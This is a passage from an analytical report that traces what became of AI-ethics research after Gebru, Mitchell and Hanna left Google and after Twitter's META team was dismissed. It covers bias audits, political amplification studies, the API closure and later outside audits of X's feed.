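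Gebru had left a company that could block a paper, but she didn't think foundation funding made her fully independent. In an article that Tech Brew quotes, she wrote that the leaders who push out people like her also control "big philanthropy". If she antagonised a funder, she would put her colleagues' jobs at risk as well as her own.

DAIR's research is closest to the old team's work on datasets. One of its first projects, led by Raesetje Sefala, used satellite images to study how the segregation of South African neighbourhoods has changed since apartheid. The analysis suggested that in one densely populated poor region, most of the vacant land had become wealthy housing between 2011 and 2017. Sefala's main innovation was a method for building the dataset. Gebru told Communications of the ACM that such work is very difficult to publish in machine learning or computer science, where researchers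 expect a new algorithm. Counting papers at the leading machine-learning conferences would therefore underestimate how much of this research continues.

The work that differs most from the team's agenda at Google concerns the people who label and sort data for AI companies. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in several countries led by the sociologist Milagros Miceli, these workers do the research themselves and are paid for it. They can name the companies they accuse of exploiting them. Miceli writes on the project's website that many funders lost interest when they realised that it was not "just another 'responsible AI' project", and that Gebru was the first to back it. Gebru and Hanna helped to write up the method. The project also used its findings in a report on the platform-work convention that the International Labour Organization was due to vote on in June 2026.

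DAIR's agenda was new and only partly overlapped with the Google team's. In *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), DAIR promised research rooted in the communities that technology affects. Some of its work follows from the team's earlier research. A datasheet describes what a dataset contains and how its makers collected it, so a natural next question is who made the dataset and under what conditions. DAIR's tools for analysing social media in Tigrinya and Amharic, and its research on wage theft, have much less to do with what the team did at Google.

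### Model cards at Hugging Face and at Google

Mitchell went to Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models for anyone to download. It is an unusually good place to work on model cards, because many developers publish there and the company can make documentation part of uploading a model. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, lists a Hugging Face guidebook on how to structure a card and a web application for writing one. It also reports that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, which gives developers an incentive to write them.

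Researchers with no role in the original project have developed model cards too. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* studied how to nudge developers into writing better cards, and *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* adapted the format to European Union regulation. This research would therefore count as having moved outside Google even if Mitchell had stopped working on it.

Google also continued to work on model cards. Andrew Zaldivar, who co-wrote the original model cards paper, helped develop data cards, a similar format for datasets, in 2022. That year Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Google's responsible-AI organisation, said it was building systems to produce both kinds of card more automatically, according to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team*.

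Outsiders can use the public model card format and design a better section on training data, but only Google can fill it in for a Google model, and the information required is often not public. In June 2026 Gebru complained to Satyanarayana (*Timnit Gebru*, 2026) that the AI field still neglects basic practices, including appropriate documentation. Model cards are widely used, but developers evidently still disclose less than the cards' inventors wanted.

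### What Google kept

Marian Croak's new centre combined the Ethical AI team with groups working on fairness in computer vision, language processing and products. Croak, who had previously worked on keeping Google's services reliable, reported to Dean. The manager who had dismissed Gebru no longer supervised the team. Hanna wrote in a post that the team's complaints had prompted the reorganisation, but that its members were the last to hear about it.

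A year after Google promised to double its AI ethics staff, Hanna told Tech Brew that this "definitely hasn't happened". Croak said the teams were growing, but Google declined to give a headcount or a timetable. Hanna had left in February 2022, three months before the year was up, and may have known little about hiring elsewhere in the division. Even a published headcount would have been hard to interpret, because Google had merged five or six teams into the division and moved an accessibility team out.

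Google had reportedly promised clearer rules for reviewing papers on sensitive topics, such as bias in its own products. Hanna called the process "arbitrary" and said that how a paper was received depended greatly on who reviewed it. Google declined to say whether it had changed anything. Baker saw pressure to do research without making concrete changes to products. Blake Lemoine, an engineer still in the division, thought Google was heading in the right direction, but confirmed that product divisions didn't have to ask for an ethics review. YouTube and the team behind Safe Search did ask, but he considered them exceptions.

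Google has reorganised this work repeatedly since then:

- When it merged Google Brain, the Ethical AI team's original home, with DeepMind in 2023, it left responsible-AI teams in its research division.
- In January 2024 it split the Responsible Innovation team, known as RESIN, which checked projects against the company's AI principles. About 90% of the team went to trust and safety and 10% stayed, wrote Chen (2024), in *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*. Its founder, Jen Gennai, left the team that month.
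- In April 2024 it moved the research division's responsible-AI teams to DeepMind. It had by then put other responsibility teams into trust and safety, where Google said it was investing more in testing.
- In September 2026 it moved DeepMind's 90-person responsibility team to global affairs, closer to the company's lobbyists. Some staff feared that the team would become less able to spot risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

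RESIN, a separate team from Ethical AI, reviewed projects. It belonged to global affairs, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, so the 2026 transfer put responsibility staff in a part of the company that had housed such staff before. A Google spokesperson said in 2024 that RESIN's work would continue in a stronger form, but gave no details. The 90 people transferred in 2026 may include some from Croak's old division, but the press reports don't establish that.

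Given these moves, somebody at Google probably still reviews its models. The moves are poor evidence of whether the Ethical AI team's own research continued, because it could have ended at any point without a public announcement.

### Did the agenda migrate?

Only some of the team's lines of work moved with Gebru, Hanna and Mitchell.

| Line of work | Who pursued it after the departures | Verdict |
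|---|---|---|
| Documentation for models | Google, at least until 2022; Hugging Face; independent researchers | Continued in house and also moved outside |
| Criticism and documentation of datasets | DAIR and its partners | Moved outside for public data; moved with loss of access for Google's own data |
| Bias tests on Google's products | Possibly the fairness teams in Croak's division and their successors | Undetermined |
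| Finding risks in models under development | Possibly Google's review teams | Undetermined |
| Criticism of large language models | Bender, Gebru, Hanna and others | Moved outside |

The lines of research that moved outside Google relied on published models, public data or argument. Outsiders can also test a Google product for bias once it is on sale, but they can't test the versions Google rejected, or compare a product before and after a repair, unless the company lets them.

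The framework for finding risks in unfinished models depends even more on working inside the company. It is meant to catch problems while the developers can still change the model, so its users need early access to the model and a procedure that obliges the developers to respond. A former team member who took the framework to a non-profit would have neither, and Lemoine's account suggests that even Google's own staff mostly lacked such a procedure.

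Google's approval process also limited what team members could publish until they left. Google would be very unlikely to approve a study in which data workers accuse technology companies by name, so the departures probably helped research of that kind.

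## Twitter's internal studies of its own algorithms

Research at Twitter depended more on internal access than most of the work that moved outside Google. Twitter's researchers studied what the company's algorithms did to people's posts, and much of that work required records of who had seen which post, which only Twitter had. The company promised more of these studies in April 2021, when it launched a "responsible machine learning" initiative that included reviews of algorithmic fairness, according to The Star's *Twitter unveils algorithmic fairness initiative* (2021). The META team led the effort, but other research groups did much of the work.

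### The image-cropping audit

From 2018 Twitter cropped photos for previews with a program trained on eye-tracking data to predict which point in a picture people would look at first. It centred the crop on that point. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a doctoral student, noticed that the preview of a photo of himself and a Black colleague always seemed to favour his own face. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) describes how other users then ran their own tests. Some put Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of one image to see which man would appear in the preview.

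Twitter replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* that its analyses so far had shown no racial or gender bias. It had compared each pair of groups 200 times, which is too few to detect a small bias. With 200 comparisons, chance alone typically moves the result about 3.5 percentage points from an even split, so a program that chose white faces 54% of the time could easily have passed the test.

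Twitter then carried out a larger algorithmic audit, meaning a systematic test of how an automated system treats people or content. Two members of META and a colleague from another research team joined randomly chosen photos of people from different groups and recorded whom the program favoured. An unbiased program would choose each group half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the differences from that standard:

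- 8% in favour of women over men
- 4% in favour of white over Black people
- 7% in favour of white over Black women
- 2% in favour of white over Black men

The researchers also tested the complaint that the program cropped photos to women's bodies. The crop missed the head in about three of every 100 pictures, for men and women alike, and usually landed instead on something like the number on a sports shirt.

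In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) traced part of the disparity to the program's use of only the highest-scoring point. If one face scores 0.51 and another 0.50, the program crops around the first. They recommended abandoning this kind of cropping, because even a program with equal rates for every group would take away people's choice of how to present themselves.

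Twitter began testing uncropped previews in March 2021 and had introduced them for standard photos on phones by the time it published the audit in May. Gizmodo credits META's finding of racial bias for the change. Users' complaints probably mattered at least as much, since Twitter had already said in 2020 that it wanted to rely less on automatic cropping.

Outsiders could repeat this audit because Twitter shared the model and the code. On 30 July 2021, Twitter opened a "bias bounty", a contest with $7,000 in prizes for people who found harms in the cropping program. Chowdhury and Jutta Williams, a product lead on the team, ran the contest, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). Researchers outside Twitter also examined the model in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*.

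### Measuring political amplification

The study of political posts depended much more on internal access. When Twitter introduced its ranked Home timeline in 2016, it randomly chose 1% of all users to keep the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. This control group had nearly two million daily active accounts. The treatment group was another random sample, 4% of users, who got the ranked feed.

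Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used the two groups to measure how ranking changed a post's audience. They counted a person as having seen a post if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. The *reach* of a set of posts was the number of people in a group who saw at least one of them that day. They then defined amplification as

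((treatment reach + 1) ÷ (4 × control reach + 4) − 1) × 100%.

The factor of 4 adjusts for the treatment group being four times as large, and the added 1 and 4 prevent division by zero. If 10,000 people in the control group and 60,000 in the treatment group see a party's posts, the party's amplification is about 50%. An amplification of 0% means a person is equally likely to see the posts in either feed.

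The control group let the researchers estimate how large a party's audience would have been without ranking. Random assignment made the two groups alike on average. People who choose the unranked feed themselves may also follow different accounts, so comparing them with everyone else wouldn't have isolated the effect of ranking.

The algorithm still affected the control group indirectly, because members saw posts that people with ranked feeds had shared. The study therefore probably understates the effect of ranking. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve the ranking system, so the treatment changed over the years.

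The researchers collected 3,634 legislators' accounts from seven countries and measured the reach of their posts from April to mid-August 2020. Twitter amplified the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing one in six countries, but in Germany the difference wasn't significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones.

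But when Huszár and colleagues compared individual politicians, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians share audiences. Suppose two members of one party each reach 100 people without ranking and 200 with it, after adjusting for group size, so each has an amplification of 100%. If they reach the same 100 people without ranking but two separate audiences with it, their party's reach grows from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300%. If a rival party's two members have the same individual reach but separate audiences in both feeds, their party's reach grows from 200 to 400, an amplification of 100%.

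The study also covered links to American news sites. Ranking seemed to slightly favour strongly right-leaning sites over strongly left-leaning ones, but the pattern varied depending on which of two organisations' political ratings the study used.

Huszár and colleagues describe Twitter's approval process, which was much easier than the one Hanna complained of at Google. Staff from public policy, investor relations, intellectual property and communications had to approve the paper, and two technical reviewers commented on it. None of them asked for changes, and the researchers knew of no paper that Twitter had blocked from publication.

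The project began in 2019, before META existed, but META took on the next question of why the right gained more. In October 2021 Twitter said this was much harder to establish and needed further analysis. Outsiders offered one explanation within days. The Washington Post's *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021) reported that conservative politicians were more often "ratioed", meaning their posts drew many more replies than likes. An algorithm that promotes whatever gets a reaction could have promoted these posts because people were mocking them. Only Twitter's staff could have tested this, by changing how much replies counted in the ranking.

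### The filter for "marginal abuse"

Twitter also had a model that scored English-language posts for "marginal abuse", meaning insults and other hostile content that didn't break its rules. Posts with a high score stayed online, but Twitter stopped recommending them to people who didn't follow the author. An author whose post was scored wrongly could therefore lose readers without knowing it.

Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022), in *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, looked for words that led the model to wrongly mark posts as abusive. They identified these mistakes in posts that human reviewers had already labelled, then used a second, simpler model to find which words best predicted them. They examined the top 350 of 6,313 words and found many names of groups, such as "gay" and "muslim", along with slurs reclaimed by the people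 they target and words such as "racist", which people often use to object to abuse.

The likely cause was the training data. Abuse is rare, so Twitter had collected extra abusive posts, and the model came to treat words common in those posts as abusive in themselves. To correct this, the researchers chose 33 keywords and added about 46,000 randomly sampled posts containing them, most of which were harmless.

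The results were modest. One measure was the chance that the model would score an abusive post without a given keyword above a harmless post with it. The gap between the best and worst keywords on this measure shrank from 0.317 to 0.264. Performance improved for some keywords and worsened for others, and the researchers couldn't find out why. The model also became slightly less accurate overall. Twitter began using a retrained version in mid-2022, but Yee and colleagues report only tests on sampled posts, so the effect on people's audiences is unknown.

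Anyone who has the model's scores, the threshold for recommending posts and a large set of labelled posts can copy this method. Without these, an outsider can't tell whether a post reached few people because the filter caught it or because it was dull.

### October and November 2022

META posted the paper on the abuse filter three weeks before Musk's takeover. *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (Belli, Yee and colleagues, 2022) followed in November, though the team had plainly not finished the study. It examined whether some racial groups' posts got more views than others'. Twitter didn't record users' race, so the researchers assigned tens of millions of American users to counties and compared the counties' racial make-up.

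For each user, the researchers divided views by the number of posts plus one, then by the number of followers plus one. They called a user "amplified" if the result was above the American median. Then they tested whether the share of amplified users in a county rose or fell with its Black or white population.

When Belli and colleagues gave more weight to counties with more users, counties where the white share of the population was ten percentage points higher had a share of amplified users about 1.5 points lower. The same difference in the Black share went with a share of amplified users about half a point higher. They call the result for the Black population not significant, but their 95% confidence interval, 0.032 to 0.073, excludes zero. A slower review would probably have caught the contradiction. The effect is tiny either way, as the Black share explains less than 1% of the variation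 between counties.

The study also can't separate race from geography. Cities may produce more posts that people want to read, and the researchers didn't adjust for the difference between urban and rural counties. They published their data for 3,099 counties so that others could make that adjustment. But the data cover posts from only nine days in September 2021, and only Twitter could supply newer data.

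Other projects never became public. A study of prompts that Twitter showed its users was waiting for legal clearance, and a dashboard to track the amplification of each party was still in testing. The dashboard may have been the greater loss, because Huszár and colleagues had measured amplification over only four and a half months of 2020. A working dashboard would have shown whether the right's advantage lasted and whether it changed when engineers altered the ranking. Joan Deitchman, a senior engineering manager on the team, wrote "All that is gone" after listing its research on amplification, transparency and ethical tools in a post that Gizmodo quotes.

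The paper on the abuse filter appeared about five months after its data ended, and the race study appeared 14 months after. The amplification study, by Huszár and colleagues, took about 17 months, coming out in a journal in January 2022, according to its publisher. With a lag that long, papers from Twitter's staff could have kept appearing until spring 2024 even if all research had stopped on the day of the layoffs.

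### A paper from 2024

One later paper looks like a continuation of the team's research on unequal attention. The original study, *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics* (Lazovich, Belli and colleagues, 2022), borrowed measures of income inequality from economics. The best known is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and approaches 1 when one person gets everything. The researchers applied such measures to the views, likes and shares that more than 100 million authors received in August 2021. They could also identify which of Twitter's recommendation systems made attention more unequal.

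A company can use these measures without knowing its users' race or sex, but the measures may miss discrimination. If the most and least popular authors swapped places, the Gini coefficient would stay the same, although the gap between their demographic groups might change a great deal.

In *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (2024), Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues found that on days when likes and shares were more concentrated, the average gap between demographic groups also tended to be larger. The correlations were up to 0.61 for single characteristics and 0.78 for combinations such as age and sex. Political affiliation on its own showed no significant correlation.

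Tomo Lazovich and Avijit Ghosh did the work at Northeastern University, using data from a panel there that links Twitter accounts to American voter records. The study covered 269 million posts from 2021 by about 175,000 users. The paper could be mistaken for delayed internal research because two of its four authors, Lazovich and Kristian Lum, had worked at Twitter, and because it discusses how the company could tune its systems.

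At Twitter, Lazovich had studied views as well as likes and shares, but only likes and shares were public for the accounts in the university's panel. The university researchers also saw an advantage in likes and shares because they reflect what readers thought of a post, though this makes them a less direct guide to what the algorithm shows people. The panel had individual records of race, which Belli and colleagues lacked. Neither group had both view counts and individual records of race, so neither could directly measure whether Twitter showed Black users' posts to fewer people.

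The paper shows that the work continued at a university, with less access, after the team closed. But it is weak evidence that anyone was still pursuing the work in 2024, because the data were three years old by then, Lazovich had moved to the US Census Bureau, and Ghosh was at Hugging Face and the University of Connecticut. The researchers did call the work ongoing, and a follow-up would be better evidence of that than the publication date. Outsiders have since used the Gini coefficient to study X's feed, for instance in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), which covers the 2024 presidential election.

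### Bias bounties and outside access

Lum was at the University of Chicago by 2024. Chowdhury became a Responsible AI Fellow at Harvard and described the takeover in *I Watched Elon Musk Kill Twitter's Culture From the Inside*.

Bias bounties have continued without Twitter's team. According to OECD OPSI, an observatory of public-sector innovation, Microsoft, Oracle and Twitter were involved in the first contest run by a project called Bias Buccaneers, which planned at least two more for 2023. Later Humane Intelligence announced ten contests over a year, with support from Google's charitable arm. In the first, participants had to predict whether a prompt would lead a language model into factual errors or bias. The format is the same as Twitter's, but Twitter had invited the public to examine a model it had used on its own site. Organisers elsewhere can do that only if a company gives them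 such a model.

META had also planned to give outsiders far more access. Twitter could share only summary figures from the amplification study because the underlying records showed what individual people had read. In 2022 Twitter announced a partnership with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for analysing data without seeing it. A researcher sends a program to the company, which runs it on its own computers and returns only the approved results. The partners planned to repeat the amplification study on artificial data first, then offer the real data in the same way.

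That September, New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter agreed to jointly support such tools, according to *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website. Two months later the team that New Zealand had planned to work with was gone, and a writer in the NZ Herald thought the work unlikely to go ahead. It went ahead at other companies. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that outside researchers used the software to audit LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and the video site Dailymotion. The LinkedIn audit involved about 70 million rows of data, according to OpenDP, whose software protected users' privacy. On Dailymotion, the top 10% of videos received 75% of all recommendations, the kind of inequality Lazovich and colleagues had measured from inside Twitter.

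### X's released code

X, as Twitter is now called, has published code from its recommendation system since 2023. Readers can check which signals the system uses and how it combines them, which could help answer the question META left open of why the right gained more. For example, if replies counted heavily, the explanation about mockery would become more plausible.

But the code can't replace the measurements, because amplification is a ratio between two counts of people and the code contains neither. Even a complete copy would give different results with different trained models, users and posts. Ghosh and colleagues note that dozens of models and hand-written rules could affect whether a single post appeared in someone's timeline. Reading the code for one model or rule therefore shows little about their combined effect.

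Researchers can simulate a network instead. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026), which refers to X's code, compares how often different recommenders show each creator's posts and calculates Gini coefficients from the results. Such a simulation can show what a type of recommender tends to do in an artificial network, but not how much more often real Canadians saw Conservative posts than they would have without ranking.

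Published code also goes out of date. According to news reports cited in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), X moved its ranking to Grok, xAI's language model, in October 2025 and began ranking the separate feed of followed accounts a month later. The second change makes it harder for outside researchers to find an unranked feed to compare with the ranked one. They had used such comparisons to continue the amplification research on a smaller scale, as in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

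| Line of work | Situation after the layoffs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in photo cropping | Twitter had already stopped cropping standard photos on phones | Ceased before the closure |
| Amplification of political parties | Outsiders make smaller comparisons; X may still measure it privately | Moved with loss of access; undetermined in house |
| Why the right gained more | Outside hypotheses, but no published tests by Twitter | Undetermined |
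| Mistakes of the abuse filter | X may still correct its models privately | Undetermined |
| Unequal attention, including by race | University researchers use public likes and shares | Moved with loss of access |
| Bias bounties | Other organisations run them, on other models | Moved outside |
| Remote access for outside auditors | Audits at LinkedIn and Dailymotion | Moved outside, without Twitter's data |
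| Effects of prompts on users | One unpublished study | Undetermined |

The fate of the control group matters most for any future study of amplification. Twitter created the group to improve its ranking system, not for research, so X had a business reason to keep it after dismissing the researchers. If X has since moved those accounts to the ranked feed, it could still pick a new random group and measure amplification from then on. But it could not recreate a group that had used Twitter since 2016 without ever having a ranked Home timeline, so it could no longer study how years of ranking change which accounts people follow.

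## Outside research on Twitter after the free API closed

Outsiders had studied Twitter for years, mostly through its application programming interface (API), before the company dismissed its own researchers. A researcher could write a short program to request every post that contained a certain word and receive them ready for analysis, instead of copying posts from the website by hand.

Common API requests included an account's followers and the users who had liked or shared a post, according to *High-level Approaches to Detect Malicious Political Activity on Twitter* (2021). In the standard free version, a search returned only a 1% sample of posts from the past seven days. A separate free tier gave academics access to the full archive. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) found that the academic tier returned almost all the posts for a wide range of search terms, except those that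 had since disappeared from the site. These missing posts matter for research on abuse because the worst posts are the most likely to disappear.

The API did not supply records of who had seen a post, so outsiders could not have used it to repeat Twitter's 2021 amplification study. It was far better suited to studying what people wrote and shared. In *RIP Twitter API*, Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024) counted 33,306 studies based on Twitter data between 2006 and 2024, on subjects from public health to detecting breaking news.

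### The new prices

In February 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free access to its API. More than 83 organisations and 450 individuals protested in an open letter, according to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research urges Twitter to keep API free*. Twitter postponed the change several times but went ahead that spring.

| Access | Price a month | What it supplied |
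|---|---|---|
| Standard, before the change | Free | Search of a 1% sample from the past week |
| Academic, before the change | Free | Full archive, at least 10 million posts a month |
| Cheapest paid plan for researchers | $100 | 10,000 posts a month |
| Enterprise | $42,000 to $210,000 | Larger volumes |

Dang, reporting for Reuters, puts the old academic allowance at about 10 million posts a month, while Nieman Lab puts it at 100 million. Either way, the $100 plan supplied at most a thousandth as much. A year of the cheapest enterprise plan would cost $504,000, more than most research grants could cover. A former employee told Dang that the company closed the academic tier because it urgently needed to raise revenue and cut costs, which suggests that silencing critics was not the main purpose.

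Murtfeldt and colleagues found that the number of Twitter-based studies grew by a median of 25% a year until 2023, then fell by 13%. Had the growth continued at that rate, there would have been about 44% more studies. The median covers 17 years and may overstate how fast the field was growing by the end. But much of the research published in 2024 probably used data collected before the closure, so the full effect would come later.

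### The survey of affected projects

In September 2023 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group of academics, journalists and campaigners, surveyed researchers at Reuters' request. It received 167 answers. Dang reports what had happened to their projects:

- 30 cancelled
- 47 stalled
- 27 moved to a different platform
- 47 continuing, some with little prospect of fresh data

The first three groups add up to 104 projects, and most respondents said the API changes had led them to cancel or pause their work. One stalled project concerned child safety. Botometer, a widely used tool for detecting automated accounts, also stopped working, according to CJR's *Q&A* (2023), an interview with Josephine Lukito, who helped run the survey.

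The survey shows that the closure disrupted a lot of research, but it can't show what share of all Twitter research was affected. The coalition, which had also organised the protest letter, sent the survey to its own members and to academic mailing lists, and people who had lost a project had more reason to answer. *The Closure of the Twitter Academic API* (Bruns, 2024) summarises a later talk on the survey, which put the share of projects stalled, cancelled or moved at about 60%. That is roughly 104 divided by the number of respondents. Dividing 104 by the 151 projects in Dang's figures would give 69%.

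The risk of a lawsuit was a deterrent as well as the price. In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published critical reports about the platform, and accused it of improperly obtaining data. Of the 167 respondents, 104 named possible legal action as a concern. A lawsuit can discourage other researchers whatever the court decides, since few could afford to defend one.

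Many researchers moved to Reddit, TikTok or YouTube. Bruns considers this spread "not entirely unwelcome", because academics had given Twitter more attention than its number of users justified. But researchers could not continue a study of Twitter's algorithms by studying Reddit, and other companies were restricting access too. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, the main tool for studying public posts on Facebook and Instagram, according to *Post-Post-API Age* (2025).

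In Lukito's survey, 47 projects were still going, which contradicts her statement to CJR that "all research pertaining to Twitter has effectively ended". The statement is least accurate for audits of the ranking algorithm, because these had never been possible with the API alone and researchers had other ways to do them.

### Test accounts

Researchers can audit a feed by creating artificial users. They set up accounts, choose whom each one follows, and have a program open the feeds at fixed times and save what X recommends. If two groups of accounts differ only in whom they follow, a consistent difference between their feeds must come from how X responds to that choice.

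*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* used 120 such accounts to study X in the weeks around the 2024 American presidential election. Earlier audits of X had often used fewer than ten. Thirty left-leaning accounts each followed ten news outlets, seven moderately and three strongly left-leaning, along with Kamala Harris, Tim Walz and the Democrats in Congress. Thirty right-leaning accounts followed the equivalent outlets and politicians on the right. Another thirty followed a balanced mix, and the last thirty followed nobody. Between 2 October and 19 November the program collected 9.79 million posts without clicking on any of them.

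The researchers wanted to know which accounts X recommended that the test account did not follow. They gave more weight to posts near the top of the feed, because people are more likely to see them. In a feed of 500 posts, the weight of the post in position r was 1.009 × e^(−0.012r), so the hundredth post counted about 30% as much as the first.

The researchers looked at the 20 users X showed most to the accounts that followed nobody. Right-leaning users received 30% of the weighted exposure among these 20, and left-leaning users received 13%. The gap was smaller among the top 100, at 31% to 21%. The partisan test accounts saw more of their own side than the balanced ones did, and the most favoured commentators appeared over 50% more.

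The exact percentages depend on a doubtful assumption. The researchers chose the weights to give the top fifth of a feed 70% of the attention, based on findings that the top fifth of an account's videos on TikTok and YouTube get over 70% of its views. Those findings describe how popular different videos are, not how far people scroll.

It is also unclear why new accounts saw more right-leaning posts. X might have favoured right-leaning users, or their posts might have been drawing the most reactions that month. Twitter's amplification study could compare the ranked feed with an unranked one, but an account that follows nobody has no unranked feed to compare. Test accounts also can't show how many real people saw a politician's posts, or whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

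### Recorded and donated feeds

A browser extension, a small program added to a web browser, can record what X shows a real person. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used one in the summer of 2023 for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. At the time, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The extension saved the first 100 posts from each feed to a file, which volunteers uploaded. At the start of the study, 784 people ran the extension, and 599 did at the end.

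Each person supplied both feeds at the same moment, so differences between people who prefer one feed and people who prefer the other can't distort the comparison. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feeds and 17.1% of the ranked ones. For liberal posts the figures were 32.0% and 33.0%. The largest difference was in posts from news organisations, which made up 26.7% of the chronological feeds and 11.3% of the ranked ones.

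These results partly answer whether the right's advantage would last, which Twitter's team had hoped to track with its unfinished dashboard. The advantage was still there in the United States eight months after the layoffs, though Gauthier and colleagues measured the make-up of feeds, not the number of people reached. Their method covers only people willing to install an extension on a desktop computer, while X could have measured all its users, including those on phones.

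Data donation is similar, but the volunteer hands over information about an account instead of recording a feed as it appears. Lukito expects it to become more common because the user consents. In the same experiment, 2,387 participants let the researchers collect the list of accounts they followed. Researchers can link donated data to the donor's survey answers to see, for example, whether people with certain opinions follow certain accounts. To learn which caused the other, though, researchers need to change something at random.

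### Paying people to switch feeds

Gauthier and colleagues did this without X's help. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, assigned each at random to the ranked or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They surveyed the users' opinions before and after, and 4,965 people completed both surveys. The results appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

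Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved several opinions to the right:

| Outcome | Effect, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 | 0.7 to 8.7 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 |
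| Holds a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | 1.8 to 13.0 |

Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Neither change significantly affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts they would still see after switching back. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years already follows such accounts, so turning it off changes less. But people had chosen their original feed, and those who prefer a chronological feed may also react differently to political posts. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they can't rule out differences in personality.

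A company could have run a much more precise trial. The effects in the table come from about 1,200 people, because only 24% of participants had started on the chronological feed, so the confidence intervals are wide. A sample a hundred times as large would have made them a tenth as wide, and Twitter's original control group was more than a thousand times as large. X could also have enforced the assignment and recorded what people saw. Gauthier and colleagues mostly had to ask participants whether they had stayed on their assigned feed, and 85% said they had always or mostly done so.

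Working independently still had advantages. In 2020, academics working with Meta switched Facebook and Instagram users from ranked to chronological feeds and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues got the same result when they switched the ranking off, but they also tested switching it on, and that did have an effect. Their surveys measured opinions too, whereas Twitter's amplification study had measured only audiences.

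The experiment would be harder to repeat now that X reportedly ranks the feed of followed accounts too, unless participants can turn that ranking off.

### Reordering a feed from outside

Researchers can also change the feed themselves. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did so with 1,256 participants during the 2024 presidential campaign and published the results in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), explains the method.

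When a participant opened X, a browser extension intercepted the feed before it appeared and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model there picked out the political posts and checked each for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of them counted as polarising. The server then returned the altered feed. The process added about three seconds to the first load.

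The researchers ran two trials side by side. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed polarising posts far down the feeds of the treatment group. In the other, with 529, it added such posts. The control groups had the same extension but saw their feeds in X's order. The extension left all feeds unchanged for the first three days, and the treatment then lasted a week.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer polarising posts raised the rating by 2.1 points compared with the control group, and seeing more lowered it by 2.5. Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of change in American attitudes. This comparison makes the effects sound more lasting than the evidence allows, because participants gave these ratings the day after the experiment ended and nobody knows whether the effects persisted. Both confidence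 intervals also come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17). Anger and sadness changed while people were using X, but the differences were no longer significant in the survey afterwards.

Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on feelings towards the other party, but they tested X's ranking as a whole, which changes many kinds of post at once. Piccardi and colleagues isolated the most hostile posts, so the two findings don't conflict. The Piccardi experiment shows what a different ranking could do, and outsiders can now test such changes without the company's permission.

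The extension can rearrange only what X has already sent to the browser. The researchers had no access to the rest of X's posts, so to add polarising posts they had to take them from other participants' feeds. They also asked participants to use X only through a web browser. Because the treatment reached a few hundred people, the experiment couldn't show how people who post on X would respond if hostile posts lost their audience. A company could test that by changing the ranking for a whole region or community.

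### Access under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act could restore some of the access outside researchers have lost. It places special duties on platforms that at least 10% of the EU's population visits each month, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking them, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit to its list of these platforms, which may help the researchers who moved there from Twitter.

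Article 40 of the act gives researchers two routes to data. Paragraph 12 lets qualified researchers get publicly accessible data, such as posts and likes, to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to elections and public health. Under the other route, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request data that the public can't see.

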